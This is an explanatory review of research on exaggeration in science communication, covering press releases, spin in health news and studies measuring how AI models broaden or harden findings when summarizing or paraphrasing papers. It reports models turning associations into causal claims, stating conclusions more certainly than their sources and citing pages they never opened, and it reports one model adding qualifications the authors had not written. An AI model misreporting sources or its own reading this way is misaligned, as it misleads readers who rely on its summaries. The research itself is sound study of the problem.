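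In an experiment with news reports about cancer research, Jensen (2008) found that readers trusted both the scientists and the journalists more when the report included the study's limitations. Trust was also higher when the report attributed those limitations to the scientists who did the research rather than to outside scientists. This is compatible with Bott and colleagues' result, since readers can think researchers are less certain of a finding and trust them more for admitting it. Adams and colleagues suggest that credibility might explain why releases with caveats got more coverage in their trial, but they did not test this.

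These studies suggest that writers who exaggerate to attract coverage overestimate how much it helps. That conclusion depends on what writers believe, and the evidence for their beliefs is indirect. Caveats are rare, and Bott and colleagues infer from this that writers expect them to confuse or bore readers.

Coverage is also only one measure of success. Sumner and colleagues counted whether news stories appeared, although Fradera (2017), in *How much are readers misled by headlines that imply correlational findings are causal?*, describes their measure as how much a piece was read and shared. A dramatic headline could still attract more clicks without persuading more editors to run the story. Bott and colleagues' ratings cannot show whether it does, because their participants were paid to read every story.

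### How readers rank causal phrases

Whether a phrase exaggerates also depends on what readers take it to mean. Adams, Sumner and colleagues (2017), in *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines*, ran four experiments in which people rated or ranked headlines by how far one thing caused another. The participants distinguished three groups of phrases:

| How causal readers found it | Phrases |
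|---|---|
| Most | "makes", "increases" |
| Less | "can make", "can increase" |
| Least | "might cause", "may cause", "linked to", "associated with" |

According to Fradera, 71 participants in one experiment scored statements out of 100 for causality. They gave direct statements such as "being breastfed makes children behave better" at least 75, and statements with "is linked to" or "is associated with" about 50. Their level of science education made no difference to the scores.

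These groups do not match the four-level scale that Wright and Augenstein used. That scale puts "associated with" below "might", so changing "associated with" to "might" counts as exaggeration, even though readers barely notice a difference. It also treats "might" and "can" alike, although readers take "can increase" as the stronger claim. Fradera reports that when the Cardiff team rechecked the 2011 releases using readers' categories, only about a fifth contained an exaggeration, and exaggerating still brought no detectable gain in coverage.

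The score of about 50 for "associated with" also shows that readers find some causal meaning in a phrase that scientists use to avoid claiming causation. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, studied these implicatures, meaning conclusions that listeners draw from a statement although the speaker did not say them. When a statement linked one thing to a higher risk of another, participants concluded that the first caused the second. When it said only "X is associated with Y", they concluded that Y caused X.

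A writer can therefore mislead readers without intending to and without departing from the source. Explaining a result can also mislead them. Researchers who report a correlation often describe a mechanism that might produce it, and *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer* found that such an explanation can lead readers to believe the relationship is causal. Each sentence may be accurate and properly hedged, but together they make one interpretation much easier to imagine than the others.

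Lay readers may also apply a finding more widely than its authors intended. Peters and colleagues found that laypeople, most of whom had university degrees, rated scientific conclusions as more generalizable, credible and important than experts did, even after adjusting for how the conclusions were phrased. A scientist who approves a press release may therefore think a sentence is suitably modest without realizing how broadly the public will interpret it.

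### How much the wording changes what readers believe

Cautious wording helps, but only partly. Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Isch, Dörr and colleagues. They gave 1,105 people summaries of cross-sectional studies. Readers were less likely to say that a study provided causal evidence when the researchers replaced its causal wording with associational wording, or added a label explaining the method's limits.

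The news site Silicon Canals reports that the participants were US adults with at least a bachelor's degree, and that each read one version of one of 28 real abstracts. The researchers then asked them to summarize the study in their own words.

| Version of the abstract | Readers whose summary made a causal claim |
|---|---|
| Original causal wording | 71.3% |
| Original wording with a note on the method | 64.2% |
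| Associational wording | 49.6% |

The difference between the original and the version with the note was not statistically significant. Removing the causal wording reduced causal summaries by about 22 percentage points, but half of the readers still made a causal claim that the text did not contain. None of the changes had a clear effect on whether people thought changing one variable would change the other. These readers were also retelling research, so the experiment shows that people can exaggerate without an audience to attract or a deadline to meet.

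On their project page, *Narrative License*, the University of Pennsylvania researchers write that they believe deliberate deception accounts for only a minority of overstatement in research papers. They attribute more of it to the desire for a clear story and to academic incentives that favour novelty and confidence. The experiment is consistent with the desire for a clear story being a cause, but it did not examine the motives of the papers' authors.

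Larger changes to a news story have larger effects. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news* (2019), Boutron, Haneef and colleagues selected 30 news stories about drug studies. Each story contained spin and had attracted attention in the press or on social media. They rewrote each story without the spin, then randomly assigned 900 members of an online patient community, nearly all of them patients, to read one version of one story. Readers rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely).

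| Type of study in the news story | Average rating with spin | Average rating without spin | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory or animal study | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trial without randomization | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomized trial | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the rewriting must have caused these differences. Besides deleting exaggerated phrases, the researchers changed every headline, removed or altered many of the expert quotations, and added cautions. For animal and laboratory studies, the standard caution was that less than 1% of drugs tested at that stage are approved for patients. The trials therefore measured the combined effect of removing spin and supplying missing information, and cannot show how much a single word such as "breakthrough" contributes.

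Even with such cautions, readers of the rewritten laboratory and animal stories rated the treatments 5.8 out of 10 on average. Many readers apparently remain optimistic about a new drug even when a journalist describes it carefully.

The size of the effect may not apply to ordinary news. When several outlets had covered the same study, the team chose the version with the most spin. About 1% of the people invited completed the task, and most of those who did were women over 50. However, more than half of the participants said they relied on health news for decisions about their health, so they were among the readers whom spin could harm most.

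### What happens when science is rewritten for lay readers

Fahnestock (1986), in *Accommodating Science*, compared reports in the journal *Science* with short articles on the same research in its popular sister magazine, published as *Science 79* through *Science 85*. One pair was about a tropical bee that feeds on dead animals. The biologist had written that the bees "appear to" break down flesh with a secretion, and that other bees in the nest "may then" convert the food. He had inferred part of this from watching tagged bees return to a carcass throughout the day. The magazine dropped both hedges and described the whole process as fact.

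The magazine also wrote that the bees eat "any animal", which the biologist had not observed, and that they are "the only species that cannot carry pollen". He had reported that the species had lost its pollen-carrying structures, but had not claimed it was the only one.

Fahnestock found a similar change in a magazine article about cheetahs, which have unusually little genetic variation. The scientists had listed other mammals with low variation, including the moose and the polar bear, because a finding is easier to believe if it has precedents. The magazine left these animals out and wrote that such uniformity is "usually found only in specially bred laboratory mice".

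Fahnestock attributes these changes to the different purposes of the two kinds of writing. A scientific paper has to convince experts that an observation is valid, so its authors hedge wherever a critic might object. A popular article has to show why the observation matters, and she argues that it does so mainly by presenting the finding as a wonder or describing its practical uses. Hedges get in the way of both, and a short article has little room for them.

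Fahnestock's second explanation comes from stasis theory in classical rhetoric, which holds that a dispute moves through a series of questions in order. In her adaptation to public debate, people ask whether something happened, what caused it, whether it is good or bad, and what they should do about it. A scientific paper usually argues about the first question. General readers want to reach the later ones, so journalists treat the first as settled. This could explain why news stories offer causes and advice that the original paper did not.

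In 1980, the psychologists Benbow and Stanley reported in *Science* that far more boys than girls scored highly on a mathematics test for gifted children. They favoured the hypothesis of "superior male mathematical ability", but acknowledged that their data fitted many alternatives. *Newsweek* removed the words "We favor the hypothesis that" and presented the rest of the sentence as the researchers' conclusion. It also used the most dramatic scores from a group of only 22 pupils, which the researchers had left out when describing the extremes.

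Fahnestock chose her examples to illustrate an argument and did not count how often such changes occur. The examples also do not show that plain language causes exaggeration. The bee article replaced "mandible" with "jaw" and "masticate" with "chew", and neither change made the claims stronger. "The bees may chew the flesh" is as easy to read as "the bees chew the flesh". The article sounded more certain because it deleted hedges and added claims, and a writer can avoid both while still using simple words.

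Some of the additions may also have come from the scientists. In an article about hibernating bears, a researcher made a striking claim about the animals' metabolism that was not in the original report. Magazine editors often interviewed scientists, and Fahnestock suspects that questions about practical uses encouraged speculation the scientists would not have offered to their peers.

### The easiness effect

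Plain language can also affect readers when the claims stay the same. Scharrer and colleagues describe the basic experiment in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims About Which They Hold Prior Beliefs*. Laypeople read arguments for causal claims about medical issues, written either with many technical terms or with familiar words in their place.

Readers of the easier version agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their own judgment. They were also less interested in consulting an expert, even though both versions covered the same complex issue, which required expertise to judge reliably. Researchers call this the easiness effect.

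Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, discuss two possible mechanisms. A reader who understands a simple explanation may conclude that the subject itself is simple, and so feel qualified to judge it. Alternatively, text that is easy to read may feel more familiar, and people tend to take familiar statements as true.

According to their review, the effect persisted when researchers described the topic as complex, attributed the text to a source with low credibility, or warned that fact-checkers disputed the content. The warnings made readers more sceptical overall, but easy texts remained more persuasive than difficult ones.

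Salzmann and colleagues extended this work to animated videos, showing 179 people videos based on either scientific abstracts or plain-language summaries of the same studies. The plain versions were easier to understand, and viewers found the studies more credible and felt better able to evaluate them. A video designed to counter the bias made no difference.

The experimental results are mixed. In one experiment that Salzmann and colleagues review, easy texts were more persuasive only when they matched what readers already believed. In others, readers found texts with references and details of the methods more credible, which suggests that a scientific appearance can also persuade. In a study of psychology papers, plain-language summaries made readers more confident about deciding without an expert, but also more interested in reading the full paper.

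A reader convinced by an accurate summary of sound research is better off than one who gives up on the technical version. But readability also makes an exaggerated claim more convincing and leaves the reader less likely to check it. This could affect anyone who judges a summary without opening the paper, including the raters whose preferences developers use to train AI models.

### How well the evidence supports each explanation

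The content analyses and the trial found no clear gain in coverage from exaggeration, and neither did the mock newsroom when only the wording changed. A moderate gain is still possible, particularly in clicks and shares, which these studies did not measure. Even if there is no gain, writers may exaggerate because they expect it to appeal to readers.

Experiments have shown that readers take "increases" as a stronger claim than "may increase", and that they often infer causes from correlational language. Some writers probably make the same inference when they read a paper and repeat it in their own version, which could explain some unintended exaggeration. Isch and colleagues' participants made and repeated this inference, but they were not professional writers.

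Experiments that varied a text's difficulty showed that easier texts make readers more confident, but it is doubtful that readability by itself causes exaggeration. The experiments did not test whether writers make stronger claims when they try to write simply. Fahnestock's examples make it plausible that writing for a lay audience encourages people to drop hedges, but these writers also have less space and face pressure to show why a finding matters. Separating these influences would require giving writers the same paper and word limit, then asking some only for simpler words and others for a more interesting story.

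## Controlled tests of assistants that summarize research papers

Researchers can control a test of an assistant more tightly than a test of a human writer, because they can give several models the same paper, repeat the request with different instructions, and compare every summary with the original. Peters and Chin-Yee tested ten models this way, using 4,900 summaries, and their study is the main evidence that newer assistants exaggerate more.

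### Design and coding

The researchers took the 25 most recent research abstracts, counting back from December 2023, from each of eight journals. Four were medical journals (*The Lancet*, *The New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*). The others were *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Human Behaviour* and *Psychological Science in the Public Interest*. These 200 abstracts produced 4,300 summaries. The other 600 summaries covered 100 full-length articles on clinical studies from the four medical journals.

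The study began in January 2024 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 and Claude 2, and in March 2025 the researchers added six newer models. They reached some models through a programming interface, which let them control the settings, and others through the company's website, as most users do. They used three prompts:

- **Simple.** A plain request for a summary.
- **Systematic.** The same request, plus an instruction to "take a deep breath" and go through the task in steps, which had improved accuracy in earlier research.
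- **Accuracy.** The same request with the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing".

Two coders classified every abstract, article and summary. They labeled a text "generalized" if its statements of results included at least one generic, present-tense claim or recommendation, and "restricted" if not. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and agreed closely with the other two. Peters and Chin-Yee mention blinding only for the third researcher, so expectations about particular models could have influenced the main coding.

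The overall score is the percentage of summaries with a generalized conclusion minus the percentage of originals with one. Among the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalized conclusion. With the simple prompt, 89 of LLaMA 3.3's summaries had one, for a net score of 69 points. The model broadened 71 of the 80 abstracts with restricted conclusions, nearly nine in ten, and narrowed 2 of the 20 with generalized ones.

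The non-medical abstracts left much less room for broadening. Of all 200 abstracts, 108 were already generalized, including 88 of the 100 non-medical ones. With the simple prompt, the four older models' summaries of those 100 ranged from 5 points below the originals to 3 points above. The newer models' published scores cover only medical abstracts. The study therefore shows broadening in medical research but provides little evidence about other fields.

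### What the score measures

The three coded features overlap. A generic is in the present tense by definition, and recommendations usually are too. In the paper's breakdown for the older models, the number of generalized summaries equals the number that changed a past-tense result to the present tense, for every model and prompt. With the simple prompt, for example, GPT-4 Turbo broadened 41 of the 200 abstracts. It changed the tense in 41 summaries and added a recommendation in only 5. In practice, the score mostly measures whether a summary states a result in the present tense.

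Some of these changes matter much more than others, as three of the paper's examples show.

| In the abstract | In the summary | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bariatric surgery "was associated" with less obesity-related cancer | DeepSeek: it "is associated" with less | Tense |
| After gestational diabetes, each additional healthy factor "was associated" with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes | ChatGPT-4o: every healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk" | Tense, and an association became a cause |
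| A vein procedure for patients at risk of losing a limb "was safe and could be performed successfully" | DeepSeek: it "is a safe and effective treatment option" | Tense, a new claim of effectiveness and implied advice |

Each of these summaries counts as one overgeneralization. The diabetes summary also moved from level 1 to level 3 of the causal scale, but the coding had no category for causal strength. A model's score therefore counts broadened summaries but doesn't measure how badly each one could mislead.

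### The trend across versions

The table gives the results for the 100 medical abstracts with the simple prompt, but the p-values come from a regression that covered all the abstracts, prompts and settings. Peters and Chin-Yee ran more than one such analysis, so they required a p-value below 0.025 for statistical significance.

| Developer | Model | Access | Points above the abstracts | p-value for the difference from the abstracts |
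|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | LLaMA 2 70B | Programming interface | 31 | < 0.001 |
| Meta | LLaMA 3.3 70B | Programming interface | 69 | < 0.001 |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Programming interface | 14 | 0.058 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | Programming interface | 30 | < 0.001 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-4o | Website | 45 | < 0.001 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-4.5 | Website | 21 | 0.047 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | Programming interface | −1 | 0.685 |
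| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Website | 11 | 0.587 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Website | 20 | 0.064 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Website | 26 | 0.008 |

Summaries from five models differed significantly from the abstracts by this standard: both LLaMA models, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The count in the paper's text is six because it includes ChatGPT-4.5, which misses the threshold.

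Scores rose between most successive versions, but OpenAI's ChatGPT-4.5 scored lower than the older GPT-4 Turbo. The six newer models averaged 32 points and the four older ones 18.5. Without LLaMA 3.3, the newer models average about 25 points, which removes more than half of that gap. The paper concludes that newer models were significantly less accurate, but none of the six regressions it describes compares the newer models as a group with the older ones.

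Peters and Chin-Yee treat Claude as an exception because none of its versions differed significantly from the abstracts. That is reasonable as a description of how often Claude generalized, but the number of generalized summaries still rose from 19 with Claude 2 to 40 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the two sets were independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for that 21-point increase would run from about 9 to 33 points. Users choosing a model in 2025 still had good reason to prefer Claude.

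### Why the trend does not isolate capability

The study compared models by release date and did not measure their capability. It included two to four models from each of three companies and one from DeepSeek. With so few models per company, one unusual release can create or remove a trend, as ChatGPT-4.5 did for OpenAI. Differences between companies were also large. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.3 were both among the newer models, but their scores were 49 points apart.

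The researchers used a programming interface for all four older models in the table, but the company's website for five of the six newer ones. A website can add instructions that the user never sees, and companies do not disclose all the settings. The rise from Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet could therefore partly reflect the switch from the programming interface to the website.

The researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo on full-length articles through both the programming interface and the ChatGPT website. Compared with human summaries of the same articles, the odds of a generalized conclusion were about 2.1 times as high through the interface and between 3.2 and 6.5 times as high in three rounds on the website. These estimates are imprecise, and the analysis of abstracts found no significant difference between websites and the interface at its usual setting. Still, testing a model through the website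 instead of the interface might have changed its score about as much as testing a new version would.

The two LLaMA models give the cleanest comparison because they share a developer, number of parameters, type of access and randomness setting. The 38-point difference between them is too large to attribute to chance. But Meta trained them differently, so something other than capability may have caused it, such as the preference training that Peters and Chin-Yee suspect.

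### When asking for accuracy backfired

Users who worry about exaggeration might simply ask for an accurate summary. For most of the models, this made the problem worse.

| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
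| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |

*Points above the 100 medical abstracts.*

Across models, the accuracy prompt multiplied the odds of a generalized conclusion by 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The paper's discussion describes increases of up to 15 points, but DeepSeek's increase was 41 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model in the table that did better with the accuracy prompt than with the simple one.

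Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to how people who try not to think of something end up thinking of it more, but they did not test that explanation. Another possible explanation is that the accuracy prompt led models to write longer summaries. A summary counted as generalized if it contained even one broad claim, so longer summaries could raise the score even if each sentence was no more likely to contain one. The regressions did not adjust for length.

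The wording of the instruction may also matter. "Inaccuracies" is vague, and a model could follow the instruction by getting the numbers right while still changing the tense. In *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026) tried a more specific request. They wrote clinical cases based on 59 statements from European guidelines on colorectal disease and asked GPT-5.2 how to manage each patient. Three experts judged whether each answer agreed with the guideline and whether its wording matched the strength of the recommendation and the evidence.

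With an ordinary question, 54 answers (91.5%) agreed with the guideline but only 44 (74.6%) had suitable wording. The model worded most of the weak recommendations too firmly, and only 5 of the 15 had suitable wording. When the researchers told the model to adjust its wording to the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence, the number of answers with suitable wording rose to 56 (94.9%).

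In this test, GPT-5.2 answered clinical questions instead of summarizing a text the researchers supplied, and Maida and colleagues collected only one answer per prompt. Still, their result suggests that an instruction works better when it specifies the quality to preserve, and it shows that a request for care doesn't always backfire.

Peters and Chin-Yee found that lowering the temperature helped more than any of their prompts. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, and at 0 the model nearly always chooses the most likely next word. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7. Many websites do not let users change this setting, so most people could not benefit.

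### Comparison with human summaries

For the 100 full-length articles, the researchers also had expert-written summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*. The assistants' summaries were significantly more likely to contain generalized conclusions than the articles (odds ratio 6.72) or the human summaries (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The human summaries were not significantly more likely to contain them than the articles.

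The gap was widest for the newer models, with odds ratios relative to the human summaries of about 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek had scored slightly below GPT-4 Turbo on abstracts with the simple prompt, so a model's rank can change with the kind of text it summarizes.

These results show that a writer can summarize clinical research without broadening it, but not that assistants are worse than people in general. The researchers didn't tell the assistants who the summaries were for, whereas the *Journal Watch* authors knew they were writing for other doctors. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that university press officers, who have more reason to promote a finding, might broaden results more often than the *Journal Watch* authors did.

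Two reports on the study overstated its findings. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings. The researchers had not compared Llama with human experts, and the "five times" figure comes from an odds ratio of 4.85, which is not a ratio of percentages. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* says that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That figure is for LLaMA 3.3 with the accuracy prompt, and the researchers did not judge whether the broader conclusions were inaccurate.

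### Is a broader summary a worse one?

Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that the study detects changes of scope but doesn't show which of them are errors. If a trial finds that a treatment worked, a reader may reasonably conclude that it works, and a summary that states this conclusion only makes the inference explicit. Grawitch adds that authors write abstracts to be brief and defensible, and interpret their results more freely in the discussion section. People often want a summary to include some of that interpretation. On this view, the researchers judged the models' ordinary summaries by the rules for abstracts.

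Peters and Chin-Yee anticipated part of this. They accept that a broad conclusion can be warranted, that generic statements make science more accessible, and that the public wants to know what a result means for them now. They judged summaries against the original text because a person who asks only for a summary has not asked for anything beyond it. Researchers may also have avoided a broader claim because they lacked the evidence for it, and a reader of the summary cannot tell when that has happened.

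Abstracts are more cautious in some fields than in others. Only 20% of the medical abstracts had a generalized conclusion, which supports Grawitch's description, but 88% of the other abstracts did. Thelwall's ratings also count against that description for six of eight journals, where the main claim was weaker in the discussion than in the abstract. In the other two journals, which cover the humanities and social sciences, the claims were about equally strong in both sections, although Grawitch singles out social scientists for drawing broad conclusions in their discussions. Thelwall measured the strength of claims rather than their scope, so the ratings only partly test Grawitch's description.

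The results for full-length articles are harder to explain by saying that abstracts are cautious. Grawitch mentions only the comparison with *Journal Watch*, but the researchers also compared the assistants' summaries with the original articles, and the summaries were still much more likely to be generalized.

The objection is a good reason not to call every coded case a mistake. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" would mislead few readers, but it counts as much in the score as an unsupported claim that a treatment is effective. The objection matters less for comparing models, because they all summarized the same abstracts and the standard was equally strict for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 11 points, and LLaMA 3.3, at 69.

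Spitale and Germani (2026) argue in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that how much a summary leaves out matters less than whether the reader can recover the missing information. By this standard, a summary could say that dulaglutide "is effective" if a nearby sentence gave the dose, the duration and the comparison with placebo. Peters and Chin-Yee's coding would still count the statement as generalized. Spitale and Germani's standard would be closer to what readers need, but researchers would have to examine the whole summary and decide which details matter.

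### How people and models interpret generics

Whether a change of tense misleads readers depends on how they understand it. In their study of generics, Peters and colleagues showed 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine to 432 people, 240 of whom had graduate or professional degrees. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce..."), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how broadly it applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. The researchers also put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, in 50 separate chats each.

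Readers rated past-tense conclusions as applying less broadly than generics, by an average of 0.36 points on a five-point scale. Tense therefore affects how readers interpret a conclusion, as Peters and Chin-Yee's coding assumes, but the average effect is modest. It was larger for psychologists and biomedical researchers than for laypeople, who read even past-tense conclusions quite broadly. So writing summaries in the past tense, as Peters and Chin-Yee recommend, may do less for the public than for experts.

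Past-tense conclusions were also slightly more credible than generics, by 0.05 points, so writers have little reason to fear that the past tense will sound unconvincing.

Both models rated generics higher than laypeople did on all three questions.

| Difference from laypeople's ratings of generics | ChatGPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| How broadly the conclusion applies | +0.25 | +0.53 |
| Credibility | +1.05 | +0.69 |
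| Likelihood of engaging with it | +0.55 | +0.42 |

The researchers then asked people and ChatGPT-5 which of four wordings would best report a statistically significant treatment effect of medium size. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment" in 52% of its answers, often explaining that it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. Only 6% of the people who made a choice preferred it, and several called it overconfident. Most favoured "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment".

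DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the generic in only 4% of its answers, but an earlier version of DeepSeek had broadened many abstracts, so a general preference for generics does not easily explain broad summaries. A model may choose cautious wording when asked directly and still write something broader in an ordinary summary. Peters and colleagues did not ask the models to summarize anything, so they could not check whether the ratings predict how a model writes. Fifty chats with one model are also closer to repeated measurements of a single participant than to a sample of fifty.

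### Evidence from newer models

Newer models have since replaced all ten models in the 2025 study, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication on models from 2026. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using Peters and Chin-Yee's paper as the text, and did not reliably find the same generalizations. Grawitch calls this anecdotal, and a single article is far too little evidence that the problem has gone.

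In the closest large test, Singha Roy and colleagues studied reports that AI agents wrote after searching the web. An AI judge scored each conclusion from 1 (a fair account of the cited evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). On one set of research questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. A human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more, so the true rates may be lower. One common fault, which Peters and Chin-Yee had also measured, was turning a result from a particular setting into a general conclusion.

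Claude had the lowest exaggeration scores in the 2025 study but not in this one. The tasks differ too much for us to conclude that Anthropic's models became worse, but a company's models may do well on one test of exaggeration and not on another.

These agents often cited sources they had not read. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the pages it cited and relied on search results for the rest. The researchers therefore gave the agents the full documents, instructions to match each claim to the evidence, or both.

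| Conclusions that scored 3 or more | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

Instructions helped most when the model had the evidence it needed to follow them. But missing evidence cannot explain why the prompt asking for accuracy backfired, because Peters and Chin-Yee gave their models the complete abstract.

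Newer models can also understate research findings. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked twelve models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-4o weakened or narrowed 15% of the authors' claims and retracted 0.2%. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% and retracted 7.9%, often by stating that the results did not establish the authors' conclusions.

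This is almost the reverse of the 2025 trend, but the request was different. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polished prose, the same models added almost no unsupported qualifications. When they asked for scientific accuracy without mentioning reviewers, most of the qualifications returned. The same GPT model might therefore understate a finding for a researcher preparing a submission and overstate it for a member of the public who wants a quick summary, but no study has yet tested one model on both tasks.

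Two doctoral students checked GPT-6 Astra's revisions against the full papers. Most retractions corrected claims or explanations that the authors had overstated, while most added qualifications were not useful to a careful reader. Many retractions were therefore unfaithful to the authors' wording but closer to what the evidence supported.

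## Controlled tests of rewriting: certainty, spin and plain language

A summary has to leave things out, so researchers must decide which omissions count as exaggeration. A paraphrase allows a stricter test because it should keep the whole meaning of the original, including how certain it sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases to measure certainty distortion, a change in how certain a claim sounds when it is paraphrased.

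Certainty and scope can change separately. "The drug may help patients" and "the drug helps patients" cover the same people, but the second sounds more certain. Both would count as generalized under Peters and Chin-Yee's coding, which measured scope.

### Measuring a change in certainty

Let *c*(*x*) be the certainty that a text *x* expresses, from 0 to 1. For an original text *x*ₒ and a model's version *x*ₘ, the difference is

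δ = *c*(*x*ₘ) − *c*(*x*ₒ)

A positive δ means that the rewrite sounds more certain. The certainty distortion (CD) of a set of rewrites is the share with any change at all:

CD = (number of rewrites with δ ≠ 0) ÷ (total number of rewrites)

A CD of 50% therefore means that half of the rewrites changed in certainty, even if only slightly. Belem and colleagues also report increases and decreases separately, and only the increases are exaggeration.

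The certainty a text expresses, *c*(*x*), cannot be observed directly. Existing classifiers score one text at a time, and they missed small changes. One gave 0.997 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version saying that they "strongly support" it. The researchers therefore had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts side by side and rate, on a five-point scale, which one presented its main finding more confidently. They did not label the original, and they ran each comparison twice with the order reversed. If the two runs picked different texts as more confident, they counted the pair as unchanged.

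To check this judge, they had 129 people each compare 20 pairs from a pool of 240. The participants agreed only weakly with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). On average, one person's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the mean rating of the others, compared with 0.47 for the judge's ratings. The judge therefore predicted the typical reader's opinion better than a single reader did. This makes it useful for averages over hundreds of sentences but unreliable for any one of them.

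GPT-5.4 mini also reports some changes in certainty that may not exist. In an early check, it reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs that the team had designed to be equally certain.

### Paraphrases and news sentences

Five models paraphrased 397 one-sentence findings from scientific papers and, in a separate task, rewrote them as a *New York Times* journalist would. They also paraphrased 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports and simplified them for patients. The team chose half of these sentences for their uncertain wording.

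| Share of rewrites that changed in certainty | Finding, paraphrased | Finding, as news | X-ray sentence, paraphrased | X-ray sentence, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

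Every model changed the certainty of findings more often when it wrote them as news, and the increase was largest for Claude Haiku 4.5. In one source sentence, studies "provide evidence that" growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate. Claude's news version began "Scientists have discovered that", and Gemini's was similar. GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence that", as it typically did with such wording, which helps explain why it changed certainty less often.

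Most of the changes were small. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs in which one text was clearly more certain, the rates for news sentences fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. One rewrite on their list of increases only replaced "we show" with "our findings demonstrate", which few readers would notice. Another changed the claim that happiness after a birth "may be" strongest the first time to say that it "is".

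The prompts probably account for some of the difference between the two kinds of text. For scientific findings, the paraphrasing prompt told models to avoid copying phrases from the source. A model that can't reuse "may" or "suggests" has to replace them, and few replacements express exactly the same degree of certainty. The X-ray paraphrasing prompt had no such ban, and the simplification prompt told models to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretation. Belem and colleagues suggest instead that models use familiar, more confident phrasings for general scientific claims because their training data contains many such claims, whereas an observation about one patient is new. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

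Brevity is another possible cause, since deleting a hedge shortens a sentence. Shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain than the original. But even among news sentences within one word of the original's length, several models increased the certainty of about 45 to 55%.

### Increases and decreases

Most models increased certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they decreased it. The exceptions were GPT-5.4 nano and LLaMA 3.3, which increased and decreased certainty about equally often on scientific findings (ratios of 0.9 and 1.0). On X-ray sentences, LLaMA 3.3 decreased certainty more often than it increased it (a ratio of 0.6).

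Limited room on the certainty scale doesn't fully explain the models' bias toward greater certainty. A heavily hedged sentence has more room to become certain than uncertain, so the team compared the least certain quarter of the scientific findings with the most certain quarter. All the models except GPT-5.4 nano made 50 to 75% of the least certain sentences more certain, but only 20 to 50% of the most certain ones less certain.

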